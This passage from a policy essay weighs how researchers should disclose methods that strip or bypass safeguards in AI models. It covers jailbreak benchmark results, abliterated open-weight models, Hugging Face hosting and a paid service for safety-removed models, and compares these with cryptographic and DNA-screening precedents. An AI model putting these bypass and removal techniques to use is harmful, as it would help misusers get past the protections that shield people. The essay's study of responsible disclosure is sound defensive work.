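A more practical complaint is that operators must decide what to replace without knowing what is broken. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and causes outages in important systems. Knowing the affected algorithm would let an organisation deal with its most exposed systems first and test replacements before changing the others.

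Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They say that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and that others besides American companies are looking for weaknesses. They also write that everyone can address the problem by following the steps the NSA has laid out. This last point is their best answer to the complaint about secrecy, because people can replace an algorithm without knowing how the attack on it works. It is a good reason to withhold the method but a less convincing reason to withhold the algorithm's name, particularly now that several experts have published plausible guesses.

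The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes between caution in disclosing a discovery and slowing discovery itself. She considers caution essential when defenders need time to assess a threat and respond, but warns that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's health, though cryptographers without one often make the same argument.)

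The government has asked for more than caution in disclosure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two people quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would determine who could do the research, unlike the voluntary scheme of the 1980s, which left the final decision to authors.

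Clearances would be especially awkward for companies that employ foreign experts. One of the sources told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. That would resemble the 1987 secrecy order on Adi Shamir and his Israeli colleagues, except that the government would deal with a few large companies that have strong reasons to cooperate.

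Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would carry on with the research, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Altman's argument is stronger for delaying publication of the details of a finished attack than for pausing research. A short delay can protect people who are replacing a weak algorithm, but a pause in research also stops the companies from discovering which other algorithms need replacing.

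### When a delay helps

A delay protects people only if somebody can repair or replace the flawed thing before attackers discover the flaw for themselves. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at an average rate of $r$ per month, and that the repair takes $T$ months. If the rate is constant, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw before the repair is finished is

$$P = e^{-rT}.$$

If it takes two years on average for someone else to discover a flaw, one that takes three months to repair has an 88% chance of staying secret until it is fixed, and one that takes a year has a 61% chance. If the average is six months, the chances fall to 61% and 14%. These waiting times are hypothetical, but they show why a period of secrecy that suits a browser update may be useless for replacing the internet's cryptography.

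The wait for cryptographic flaws may have become short. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, which is little for a large AI company or a government. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in current cryptography, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic's pause began in October, so a Chinese company that far behind could have comparable abilities by January 2027, before Chrome's March deadline and the American companies' own switch.

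The estimate is rough, and having an equally capable model doesn't guarantee the same discovery. But the formula is probably too optimistic because it treats $r$ as constant. In practice, $r$ is likely to rise as models improve, and it may rise further once people learn from an announcement that there is something to find. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, but only a few dozen people outside government were working on cryptography then, so it isn't safe to plan on that much time now.

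Replacing an algorithm also leaves some damage in place. An eavesdropper who recorded encrypted messages before the switch still has them, and may be able to read them later if the weakness affects the method that protected the messages' keys. Nobody can add better encryption to those recordings, just as nobody can repair a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

For downloaded copies, $T$ has no limit, so the chance of keeping the flaw secret until the repair is finished falls towards zero. Private notice can still help people who aren't using those copies. The developer can improve its next release, companies that host the model for customers can add filters, and developers of similar hosted models may need a warning. They could all act within a few months, so a researcher who studies an open-weight model has good reason to notify them, even though the most exposed copies will remain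 unrepaired.

Notice about an open-weight model is most useful before its developer releases the weights, when the developer can still change the model or keep it hosted. Outside researchers can give notice that early only if they get early access. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, about as long as CIRG's members had with the lattice papers. Two weeks may be enough for outside testers to show that a safeguard fails, but it gives the developer very little time to build a better one. A developer that invites such tests has to be willing to postpone the release if the safeguards prove weak.

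After the release, the usual 90-day period has little to do with what the developer can do. A deadline tied to the developer's next release would make more sense, because a fix can then reach the users who want it. In the threshold model, this head start lets defences begin preventing harm on the day of publication.

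## Restricted access and the rules of conferences and model hosts

A delay usually applies to a whole paper, although some parts may be much more dangerous than others. Researchers can instead restrict access to only the more dangerous parts. They could publish the finding that a safeguard fails, with success rates and a general explanation, and share the code and test prompts only with vetted researchers who want to check the result. They could keep the model's accurate answers to questions about weapons within the team, because labels recording whether the model complied are enough to recalculate a success rate.

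Authors already make these choices paper by paper. Shared rules would have to specify who decides, who gets access and what happens when someone objects.

### Navaie's disclosure ladder

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that researchers normally release their code, data and models, and document any exception. Navaie sets out their options in four levels. The examples in the last column are illustrations that do not come from Navaie.

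| Level | What researchers release | Possible use in safeguard-removal research |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, tests and overall results | A study of a small model with little dangerous knowledge |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, weights or attack details that would help a misuser | A paper that gives success rates but no working prompts |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive parts, to vetted outsiders under agreed terms | Code for a team that wants to repeat the tests |
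| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for holding it back; the material itself later | A method that works on a hosted model, until the developer fixes the flaw |

L2 concerns who gets access and L3 concerns timing, so the levels don't form a single scale from open to closed. They also don't cover material that should never be released. L3 makes sense only if the risk will eventually fall or someone will find a way to reduce it. The risk from an edited model may fall once much better models are available, but working instructions for a weapon could stay dangerous for decades.

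Under Navaie's procedure, a committee must approve each restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the field. The members fill in and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the harm is, and how large.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it.
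4. Which level of the ladder applies.
5. When, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider.

A public log then records the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the committee members' names. Anyone affected can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee reviews the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. For research that people will use to justify deploying a model or writing a regulation, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical experiments.

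This is much better protection against unnecessary secrecy than George Davida had in 1978. But Navaie's committee meets only when somebody proposes a restriction, so a researcher who wants to put everything online never has to face it. The procedure also treats a missing part of the form as grounds for refusing the restriction. That makes sense for stopping a company from hiding embarrassing results, but it is a poor rule for an edited model, because completing the form a week later can't undo a release.

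Navaie's scoring system gives authors some reason to think about restrictions. A paper can get full marks for transparency without releasing everything if its authors list what they withheld, explain why, say how others can get access and set a condition for reconsidering. So far Navaie has tried the scoring on eight published papers, and the committee procedure is still a proposal.

Restricted access is meant to let other researchers check results, but few may be doing so even when they can. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie alone coded it. Only one of the ten met the pilot's standard for transparency, so outsiders may have lacked the material to check the others. Still, authors who release an edited model so that others can repeat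 their measurements should consider how likely that is.

### The rules of the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, used a split of this kind in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and to 18.65% of the same requests reworked with known jailbreak techniques.

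The public report contains each model's overall result, the results for 11 kinds of harm averaged across all eight models, the scoring rules and the error rate of the automatic judge. It does not identify the 12 techniques or include the reworked prompts, the code or details of how the judge works. MLCommons reserves these for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code.

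All the techniques came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so on the marginal-risk argument MLCommons could have published them. But a tested collection would save attackers the work of sorting good techniques from bad ones. Maple and colleagues also wanted to keep the prompts private because a developer could train its model to refuse those particular prompts, which would improve the model's score even if it stayed just as easy to get past in other ways. This second argument for secrecy is much stronger for a benchmark, which people will reuse, than for a single paper.

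Maple and colleagues also withheld each model's results for particular kinds of harm, mainly because they were not accurate enough. The benchmark has only 24 basic prompts for each kind. If a model answers 10% of them unsafely, the sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{24}} \approx 0.12,$$

or 12 percentage points either way. The automatic judge's mistakes come on top of that. Naming one model as the easiest to misuse for weapons on such evidence could send misusers to it and could also be wrong.

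Even with better measurements, decisions about what to publish will depend on the kind of harm. Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic outcome, whether the content has a lawful use, and whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all models. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for each model, because child-safety experts told them that organisations fighting this abuse would find the results valuable.

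The developers of the eight models had little power to stop publication, because they could object only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Less reassuringly, some of the benchmark's authors work for AI companies, and the only outside look at the attack code came from a member of the consortium. Independent researchers therefore have to take more on trust than they do with TamperBench, whose attacks anyone can run.

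### The precedent in DNA screening

The best-developed example of restricted access comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer is ordering the code for a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. Most of this software looks for similarity to known sequences. In 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used open-source AI tools to generate thousands of digital designs for altered versions of the poison ricin. When DNA companies ran these designs through their screening software, nearly all passed, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

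Horvitz took an early paper to a workshop that October, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told him and his colleagues that they probably didn't want to distribute it. They instead followed the usual order of coordinated disclosure and brought DNA companies and biosecurity organisations into a confidential effort to repair the software.

In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann recalls that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. Making sure it worked for more than ricin took longer, and the group extended its tests to 72 proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the confidential work took ten months. Around July 2024, the group told an industry consortium with more than 40 members in ten countries about the flaw and the updated software. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the updates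 greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to still work.

The researchers spent far longer deciding what to publish than making the first repair. According to Wittmann, the decision took a year and a half to nearly two years. Some experts wanted everything published so that others could build defences, and some wanted nothing published. When the group submitted a version without the most sensitive details to the journal *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of those details.

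The solution was to give the sensitive material to an outside body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. It controls three tiers:

- the altered protein sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught;
- the code that produced them.

Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS explained in the podcast how the group drew these lines. For each kind of data, it asked how much publication would help someone who could set up the open-source tools alone anyway. This applied the marginal-risk argument to each part of the study separately. The group could then publish more than it had first intended, and the October 2025 paper in *Science* includes much that the December 2024 preprint left out.

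The second tier has a close equivalent in safeguard-removal research. A list of harmful prompts that also shows which wordings got past which model is much more useful to an attacker than the prompts alone, which often pose little risk. Many lists of prompts are already public.

People who want the restricted material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. Anyone the committee turns down gets a list of reasons and can reply. The scheme also provides for making material public once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

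The group used the scheme again in July 2026. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the repaired software could still recognise the altered sequences when they were cut into short pieces. Two of the four tools could do so without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. The data are available only through IBBIS. The follow-up shows that restricted data can support further defensive work, but it provides little evidence of how easily outsiders can get access, because its team was the *Science* paper's 12 authors and one newcomer.

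The repair is the hardest part to copy. DNA companies run their own screening software and want it to work, so they resemble the developer of a hosted model. By the time anyone could apply for the altered sequences, the software would probably already catch most of the dangerous ones. But a removal method for an open-weight model would go to approved researchers while it still worked on every downloaded copy, so a leak would do more damage. Alexanian also points out that a biological threat can't hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it, which gives defenders another chance to step in. Defenders wouldn't have that extra chance with an edited model that writes attack code.

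### Who vets, who pays and who is left out

IBBIS is separate from Microsoft but not fully independent of the paper, because Alexanian co-wrote it. Her knowledge of the data helps IBBIS judge requests, but her authorship could make a request from a critic of the paper awkward. A similar body for AI would do better to keep authors out of decisions about their own material.

Alexanian says the committee assumes that most applicants should get access and looks for reasons to refuse them. This works if an applicant's identity and affiliation are reasonably good evidence of what they will do. In biology, a legitimate applicant is usually affiliated with a laboratory or a screening company. Someone who tests AI models may have only a laptop and an online pseudonym, so a committee would have much less evidence to judge them by.

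Restricted access also costs money for as long as the material stays dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, which a doctoral student who has edited a model can't afford to do. Young used an automatic gate for five edited models, which costs almost nothing because nobody reads the requests. One body serving many research groups could spread the cost, perhaps with money from funders or AI developers. However, developers would then be paying the people who decide who may see evidence against them.

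Restricted access will exclude some good researchers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio*, a framework for access to biological AI tools, recommends stricter access for riskier tools but also says that security should not undermine equitable access. IBBIS tries to address this by accepting applicants without a recognised institution if they can explain why they have none. Nationality may be a harder problem, because US export rules can cover material that isn't fully public. A careful American team may therefore decide that approving a colleague abroad isn't worth the legal trouble.

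Confidentiality agreements deter leaks but can't undo them. Microsoft describes the agreements and does not set out what would happen after a breach. Suppose that each of $m$ approved people has a chance $q$ of leaking the material, on purpose or by accident, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

If each person given access independently has a 1% chance of leaking the research, which is a guess, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten people and 39% with 50. Giving access to enough people to be fair therefore makes a leak more likely. Ralph Merkle's paper on ciphers leaked through one of his colleagues in 1989.

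Researchers who have edited a model could avoid some of this risk by keeping it on their own server and letting approved people send it prompts, so that nobody else has the file. They could also see the prompts and cut off anyone who abused the access. Approved users could check how often the model refuses, but they couldn't study its weights.

### What conferences and preprint servers can enforce

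*Science* had influence over the DNA paper because the researchers wanted to publish there. Machine-learning conferences have similar influence, since acceptance at a well-known one can make a young researcher's career. They already ask authors about misuse, but they usually push harder for openness.

NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse are asked what safeguards they have used. In its guidance, NeurIPS suggests usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters, and asks for a good-faith effort. The checklist also covers whether authors have made their code and data openly available so that others can reproduce the results. Authors can answer "no" to either question and explain why.

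The question about misuse is easy to satisfy because, on a generous reading, uploading an edited model with a notice that it is for research only counts as adopting a usage rule. Under the conference's broader code of ethics, researchers are expected to consider security risks and harmful uses of their work. Reviewers can refer a doubtful paper to specialist ethics reviewers, and the organisers can reject it. But neither document defines what a dangerous paper on safeguard removal would look like, so much of the outcome depends on which reviewers an author gets.

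The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, asks for more reasoning and requires every paper to discuss the ethics of the work. Its guidelines tell authors to identify the people the research could affect and to consider separately whether to do the research and whether to publish it. Its open-science policy expects them to share code and data or justify withholding them. As in Navaie's scheme, the burden of explanation falls on authors who withhold something, though the ethics discussion at least requires the others to explain why release is acceptable.

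A conference can't simply reject removal research as a topic, because defensive research often looks much the same. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, found that training a model to reason can mask its earlier refusals without erasing them, and they published code that restores them. To do this, they had to identify which components were suppressing the refusals. A ban on studying how refusal works inside a model would have blocked their work as well as Arditi's.

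Timing is the bigger obstacle. If a preprint and code are already online, rejecting the paper punishes the authors without protecting anyone. It may still discourage other researchers if they know in advance what will get a paper rejected.

The preprint server arXiv acts earlier, since its volunteer moderators screen papers before they appear there. They check mainly that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject area, and they don't assess how someone could misuse it. arXiv has tightened its rules before. In October 2025 its computer science section, overwhelmed by survey articles and opinion pieces, many of them written with AI, began accepting these only after a journal or conference had accepted them. It could ask anyone submitting a removal paper to state what they had released and whom they had notified. Moderators handle too many papers to realistically judge how dangerous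 each one is, and an author they turned away could post the same file on a personal website within minutes.

### Licences that forbid removing safeguards

The developer of an open-weight model can set its own rule in the licence. Google's terms for several Gemma models forbid attempts to get around safety filters, and Meta has used a similar clause for some Llama models. Many other developers use standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which can't contain such a ban because the accepted definition of open source rules out restrictions on what people use the software for.

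A clause like this has some legal force, but to enforce it the developer has to find the person who broke it, who may be anonymous and in another country, and decide that a lawsuit is worthwhile. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't, the developer can probably act only against someone who accepted the terms, not against a stranger who got the file from someone else. Complaining to the site that hosts an edited model is quicker and cheaper than suing, so in practice the developer relies on the host to enforce the licence.

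Licences restrain careful people most, as Young's decision to withhold the edited Gemma models showed. A licence clause without an exception for research can also stop people from showing that a safeguard is weak, and the developer may not mind that result. Developers who want the clause to reduce misuse could allow good-faith testing and ask testers to report what they find.

### Hugging Face's policy

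Unlike conferences and licences, Hugging Face can remove the file from the place where most people look for it. In July 2026 it hosted the more than 6,500 models that Stokel-Walker counted. That month the company also confirmed that an attack powered by an AI agent had hit its systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*).

The company's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker notes, removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that the model was designed for any of these purposes. For most models edited this way, it is therefore unclear whether the policy forbids them.

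In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another edited version by the same creator, which did not advertise that use in its name. Users must accept conditions before downloading this second version, and its creator says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face also left up models from other developers whose descriptions promoted them for cyberattacks. The makers of one say it produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

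If the name was what counted, the rule is almost useless, because an uploader can change it in seconds without changing how the model works. The conditions on the remaining version don't add much either. On Hugging Face, uploaders decide whether to require such conditions and whether to read requests or approve everyone automatically. Access can therefore look as controlled as it is at IBBIS even when nobody checks anything.

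There is a reasonable case for hosting edited models. Security testers sometimes need a model to write an attack on a network they have permission to test, or to explain a piece of malware. A model with safeguards may refuse because it can't tell the testers from criminals. Models also refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and some users object on principle to a company deciding what they may ask. The developer of one removal tool calls refusal training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it only turns a model into "an answering machine".

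That developer also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Chinese-language report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The developer is hardly neutral, having made such a tool, but 10a Labs' figures can't confirm or refute the claim, because most of the projects it counted could be used for good or bad purposes.

Alan Woodward objected to making these models available to everyone, but he accepts that they help security professionals investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. These positions are close, because professional testers can show who they are and what they are working on. Their needs justify giving them access after a real check, but don't require anonymous downloads for everyone else. An access check doesn't answer the separate objection to companies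 deciding what people may ask, because somebody would still be deciding who gets access.

Arditi has called for a middle ground between models that a developer fully controls and models with nearly all their restrictions removed. He would like researchers to study how people could customise a model while keeping some of its safeguards. A security firm, for example, might get a model that discusses malware freely but still refuses to help with biological weapons. Such models would meet much of the legitimate demand, though someone with the weights could presumably remove the remaining refusals too.

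Stricter rules at Hugging Face would push some uploaders to other sites, including some outside the reach of American and European law. The rules could still reduce misuse, because people who would download an edited model only if it were easy to find are the least likely to look for it elsewhere. Stokel-Walker argues that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the site's handling of these models an even bigger issue. Nvidia, a large public company, may be more sensitive to criticism from governments and customers than Hugging Face was on its own, but the sale won't clarify what the policy forbids.

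According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, a company has sold subscriptions to hosted edited models since September 2026, so its customers don't need to download them. The company says the service is useful for security testing and for producing training data. Hosted access also removes one of the last practical obstacles for unskilled misusers, because the largest edited models need data-centre hardware that few individuals have.

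A paid service is in some respects easier to control than a file. Its operator has an address and a bank account, can record what customers ask, and can turn them away. Payment firms and data centres can refuse to do business with it, and a court could shut it down for every user at once.

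## Which norm fits which kind of finding

Four hypothetical findings cover most of the decisions a researcher in this field might face: a new bypass of a hosted model, a small variation on a known way to remove safeguards from open-weight models, the first result to defeat a safeguard people had thought durable, and a ready-made tool for removing safeguards from a highly capable open-weight model, or a copy of such a model with them already removed. For each, it helps to ask whether anyone can repair the flaw, how soon others would find it, which part of the publication would enable misuse, how bad the worst plausible use would be, and what defenders would lose if the researcher withheld the finding.

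Severity alone doesn't determine which norm fits a finding. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the potential harm is greater, a publication that helps attackers does more damage, but one that helps defenders also prevents more.

### Case A: a new bypass of a hosted model

When prompts can bypass a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can repair the flaw for every user, at least against the wording in the report. Others will probably find the flaw soon, since anyone with an account can try prompts. Misuse could be serious because hosted models are the most capable. In October 2026 the top eight models on one independent leaderboard were all closed, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). But most of the danger comes from the exact prompts and the code that generates them. Defenders lose little if these are published a few weeks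 late, though they would lose more if the researcher told nobody about the flaw.

These answers favour coordinated disclosure. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) was submitted after its researchers had sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Disclosure was still under way at that point, yet the paper also offers a database of prompt templates so that others can reproduce the work. If the templates became public before the developers had finished their fixes, attackers got the most useful part of the work while the models were still vulnerable.

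*ADVERSA* (2026) took nearly the opposite approach. Its author withheld the working prompts, offering them to researchers on request, but notified none of the three developers because the general techniques were already in the literature. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues suggests that this reason isn't good enough. It used only known techniques, which raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on average in the three smaller models, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Eight models are too few to say much about size, but a developer who knows that a technique exists can't assume that its own model resists it.

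### Case B: a small variation on a known removal method

Nobody can repair downloaded copies of a model, but attackers already have a method equivalent to the new one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early study that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing. A variation that cut the cost to $150 would make no difference, and the worst use of the model would stay the same.

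Defenders would lose a little if the paper were never published. *From Latents to Wires*, for example, tests a defence as well as a removal method. The researchers spread a watermark (a hidden identifying signal) through a model and measured how much harder this made the watermark to remove.

The paper can therefore appear immediately, but releasing the code and the edited model needs more thought. If the variation really is small, other researchers can adapt existing code to test it, so new code mainly helps people who couldn't do that themselves. Releasing a new edited model is also hard to justify. People who build defences need some fixed models to test against, as *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* argues, but the more of these are already online, the less useful another one is.

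### Case C: the first defeat of a durable safeguard

Developers might come to rely on filtered training data, which withstood extensive retraining in tests by O'Brien and colleagues, and a researcher might then find an easy way to restore the missing knowledge. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes another possible durable safeguard. Adding text about well-behaved AI to a model's early training cut misaligned behaviour (roughly, acting against human intentions) from 45% to 9% in tests, and the effect persisted through later training. Researchers have tried both approaches only at fairly small scale, and people could easily come to trust such a method before enough researchers had tried to break it.

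Nobody could fix the flaw in copies of the model that have already been released. These copies might be unusually dangerous, because the developer may have released a more capable model than it would have without the safeguard. It is hard to say how soon others would find the flaw. Since neither attackers nor defenders know about it yet, publishing it would help both a lot.

For some findings, a few sentences describing the method might be enough for a competent engineer to remove a safeguard, so withholding only the code would protect very little. But if defenders heard nothing about the finding, other developers would go on releasing models with a safeguard that doesn't work.

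The researcher would do best to announce that the safeguard fails before publishing the method. The first step would be to tell a government AI institute and the developers who use the safeguard, and to give an outside team enough information to confirm the result. The public announcement should follow within weeks, because somebody may be about to release a model that depends on the safeguard. Access to the method could stay restricted for a few months, but not much longer, because the announcement would start other people looking for it, just as cryptographers began guessing which algorithm was weak within days of the NSA's warning.

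Findings about some broken safeguards can be published without these precautions. Qi and colleagues published their results on two tamper-resistant training methods in full, which seems right because few people were probably relying on this kind of training. None of the ten widely downloaded 2025 models that Casper and colleagues examined reported using it.

### Case D: a tool for, or edited copy of, a highly capable model

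Nobody can recall a copy of a model like GLM-5.3 once it has been released with its safeguards removed. Such a copy would greatly help people who can't remove the safeguards themselves, since that one file is all they would need, but it would add little for specialists, who could make their own within days.

The worst plausible use is very serious, because GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on software that millions of people use. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that frontier capability was now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", Stokel-Walker reports. Kurtz sells protection against such attacks, but evidence from image generators also suggests the worry is reasonable. According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools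 for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Image models differ from language models, but the example shows that a modified model anyone can download may become the standard tool for a serious crime.

Restricting access to the weights of an altered model would hurt defenders less than restricting other kinds of findings. Defenders mostly need measurements of what the model can do, and the researcher can publish those. Vetted testers can send prompts to a copy on the researcher's server, and the few who need the weights can apply for them.

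The norm needn't be as strict for weaker models. In the collection that 10a Labs studied, 41% of entries had between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Many of these probably can't do anything very dangerous even when they comply with harmful requests.

| Finding | Norm the answers favour | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. New bypass of a hosted model | Private notice to every affected developer; findings public after the fix or the deadline; working prompts later or on request | Attackers already use it, so only a few days' delay makes sense. It also works on open-weight models, so the prompts should stay restricted for longer. |
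| B. Small variation on a known removal method | Paper public at once; notice to the developer for its next release; code only if testers need it; no new edited model | It works on models that resisted older methods, or it removes most of the skill required. Either would mean that the variation isn't small. |
| C. First defeat of a durable safeguard | Private notice and outside confirmation; the fact of the failure public within weeks; the method after a few months | No dangerous model relies on the safeguard, or somebody else has published the method. Either would justify full publication at once. |
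| D. Tool for, or edited copy of, a highly capable model | Measurements public; access for vetted testers only | The model turns out to have little dangerous ability, or tests show that an equally capable and compliant copy is already public. |

### Publishing everything

Some researchers would reject most of these restrictions. During the 2019 dispute over GPT-2, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that people could study the threat and learn to detect it. They released the code first and the largest version's weights several months later. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusal training, defends open tools because he considers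 such training censorship.

The best argument for publishing these methods is that capable attackers rebuild whatever researchers withhold, while independent testers and small security firms have to go without it. Secrecy may also let the companies under test decide who can test them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute makes a related argument about the models themselves, that keeping them open prevents a mass concentration of power.

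The argument is weaker for downloaded models, because it assumes that defenders can turn what they learn into protection. Its supporters can reply that the model's developer isn't the only defender. A browser maker, for example, could use an edited model to find its own bugs before an attacker does. This reply has some force, since Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But Anthropic restricted access, so the example shows that many defenders can benefit from a powerful model without everyone else getting it too, although the defenders Anthropic didn't select went without it.

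Oddly, the argument for openness can also rest on opposite claims about danger. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a similar model, he wrote that these models were dangerous and that this made openness more necessary. If models should be public whether or not they are dangerous, the danger has no effect on the decision to publish.

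### Publishing findings but restricting tools and edited models

Maple and colleagues hold this position for their benchmark, and many individual papers follow some version of it. *Babel* (2026), which tests commercial models, restricts access to its code and censors sensitive outputs. *JailBound* (2026) makes its code and overall results public but withholds the attack records, the generated prompts and the saved copies of models.

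This approach tries to give researchers what they need to understand a weakness without giving unskilled misusers something ready to run. The history of removal methods supports it. People began uploading edited models much faster once an easy tool appeared, well over a year after Arditi and colleagues' paper.

The gap between a paper and a usable tool may be closing. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published descriptions of attacks into working programs, and acknowledges that this may make misuse easier. If software can do this, publishing the method but withholding the code will protect less as coding models improve.

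Supporters can correctly answer that somebody still has to run the system and pay for the computing, but this mostly justifies restricting edited models, because having the model file would save a user both steps. For code, the objection largely holds. An author who wants to keep a method away from unskilled misusers will increasingly have to leave something out of the paper, and then other researchers can't check the result.

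### Requiring outside review for the most dangerous cases

Under this position, authors would need outside advice before publishing an edited copy of a very capable model or a way to bypass a trusted safeguard. Navaie comes closest, with a standing body for research that will justify a deployment or a regulation, and a committee that includes outsiders. But Navaie's committee approves restrictions, while this position would require it to approve releases.

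The case for a review panel is that authors are otherwise judging their own work. They have career reasons to publish and can't see what other teams are about to release. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* describes the effect of an open release on marginal risk as contested, but its authors still had to settle the question for their own paper. A panel could apply the same standard to every paper it reviewed and track their combined effect. It would need to review only a few papers a year, which would avoid most of the work of reviewing the whole field.

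Critics can reasonably fear that reviewers would suppress results that merely embarrass a company or government. Navaie similarly worries that exceptions for dangerous material could become a cover for "selective opacity" if nobody has to justify them. A fixed deadline and a public log with the reviewers' names would help. The panel could also advise without a veto, so that an author who disagreed could publish after the deadline.

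Getting people to submit their work for outside review is harder. A researcher who has defeated a trusted safeguard has a reason to submit, because outside confirmation makes a surprising result easier to believe, but the developer of a removal tool has no such reason. Outside review would therefore work best as an addition to the restrictions on tools and edited models, used in the rare cases when a trusted safeguard fails.

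### Governing the release of weights instead

All of these norms may be aimed at the wrong people. A removal method is dangerous only if somebody has released a capable model to use it on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that only developers make that decision. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that get stricter as models become more capable. In some high-stakes fields, developers might give the weights only to verified users.

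A rule for developers would have far fewer people to watch. In 10a Labs' data, 57% of edited models and their repackaged copies derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Meta's Llama family accounts for 52% of the Western part and Alibaba's Qwen for 80% of the Chinese part, so the two families together supply about

$$0.57 \times 0.52 + 0.38 \times 0.80 \approx 0.60,$$

or 60%. (This is approximate, because 10a Labs could not identify every original.) Two companies are much easier to regulate than more than a thousand producers of edited models.

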